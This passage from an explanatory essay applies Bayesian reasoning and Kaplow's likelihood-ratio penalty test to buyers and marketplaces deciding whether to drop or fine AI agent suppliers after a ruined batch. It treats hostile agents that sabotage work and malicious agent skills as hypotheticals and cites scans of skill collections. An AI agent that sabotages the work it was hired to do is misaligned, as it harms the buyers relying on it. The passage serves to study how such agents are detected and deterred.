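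The long record is still good evidence that something is wrong, and a buyer might leave whether its partner is careless or hostile. But the buyer needs to know which it is to decide whether adding a check would solve the problem, and the original motive reader is useful again here. If it flags careless agents no more often than careful ones, a flag raises the chance that the partner is hostile from 32 to 88 per cent, and a clean reading lowers it to 9 per cent.

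Researchers draw a similar distinction when they study skills, which are add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) measures malicious intent separately from risky capability. It cites an earlier observation that a skill with harmless content can still be risky because it gives an agent too much authority.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can also exaggerate the strength of the evidence if the pieces are related. A British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the figure for one death, 1 in 8,543, which assumes that the deaths were unrelated. But shared genes or surroundings may put a whole family at risk. An appeal court later overturned her conviction. Similarly, if one software fault garbled all five of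 a supplier's bad files, the files are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

A motive reader can create the same problem if it is shown the loss. If seeing a ruined batch led it to flag 20 per cent of honest agents instead of 5 per cent, a flagged agent with a ruined batch would have a 45 per cent chance of being hostile, not 77 per cent. The buyer can avoid this by hiding the result from the motive reader.

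### When nobody knows how many agents are hostile

The calculation also needs the share of partners that are hostile, which a buyer may not know. Scans of public skill collections show roughly how hard such a share is to measure. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16 per cent. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 in a separate scan but left some suspicious skills unreviewed for lack of time. It also found that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once, so the true rate can change quickly. The share of hostile agents among a buyer's partners could be quite different from the share of malicious skills in these collections.

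The buyer can try a range of plausible values for the share of partners who are hostile, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends for trials. If that share is between 0.16 and 10 per cent, the probability of hostility after a ruined batch and a flag is between 20 and 95 per cent. Even the lowest figure is just above the 20 per cent threshold, so the buyer can drop the partner without knowing the exact share. After a ruined batch alone, the probability is between 1.6 and 53 per cent. The right decision then depends on the exact share, which the buyer doesn't know, so there is good reason to look for more evidence before deciding.

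### Fines need a different calculation

The exclusion threshold is for deciding whether to deal with an agent again. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that a penalty meant to influence behaviour needs a different test. It should apply when

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} > \frac{\text{Chilled} \times \text{Loss}}{\text{Deterred} \times \text{Gain}}$$

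where $H$ now means that the act was harmful. "Deterred" is how many harmful acts a small increase in the chance of a penalty prevents, and "Gain" is the benefit of preventing each one. "Chilled" is how many useful acts the same increase discourages, and "Loss" is the value of each. The share of agents that are hostile does not appear.

Suppose that raising the chance of a fine for sabotage by one percentage point prevents one act of sabotage, which saves $40,000. Raising the chance of a fine for honest work by one point discourages 50 orders worth $4,000 each, or $200,000 in total. That loss is five times the saving, so a marketplace should fine suppliers on any evidence that is more than five times as likely after sabotage as after honest work. A ruined batch is ten times as likely, so it justifies a fine by itself, even though 83 per cent of the suppliers fined would be honest. A buyer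 that drops suppliers only when the chance of sabotage is above 20 per cent would keep them, because the chance is only 17 per cent.

If the fines stopped all sabotage, the marketplace would know that every ruined batch was an accident. It would still have to collect the fines, because sabotage would otherwise return. Holmström describes the same oddity in employment contracts, which reward and penalise workers "as if the principal were making inferences" about their effort, even though the employer already knows that the contract will make them work hard. If a fine is meant to teach carefulness, it also matters whether the agent or its operator could have prevented the loss, which neither formula takes into account.
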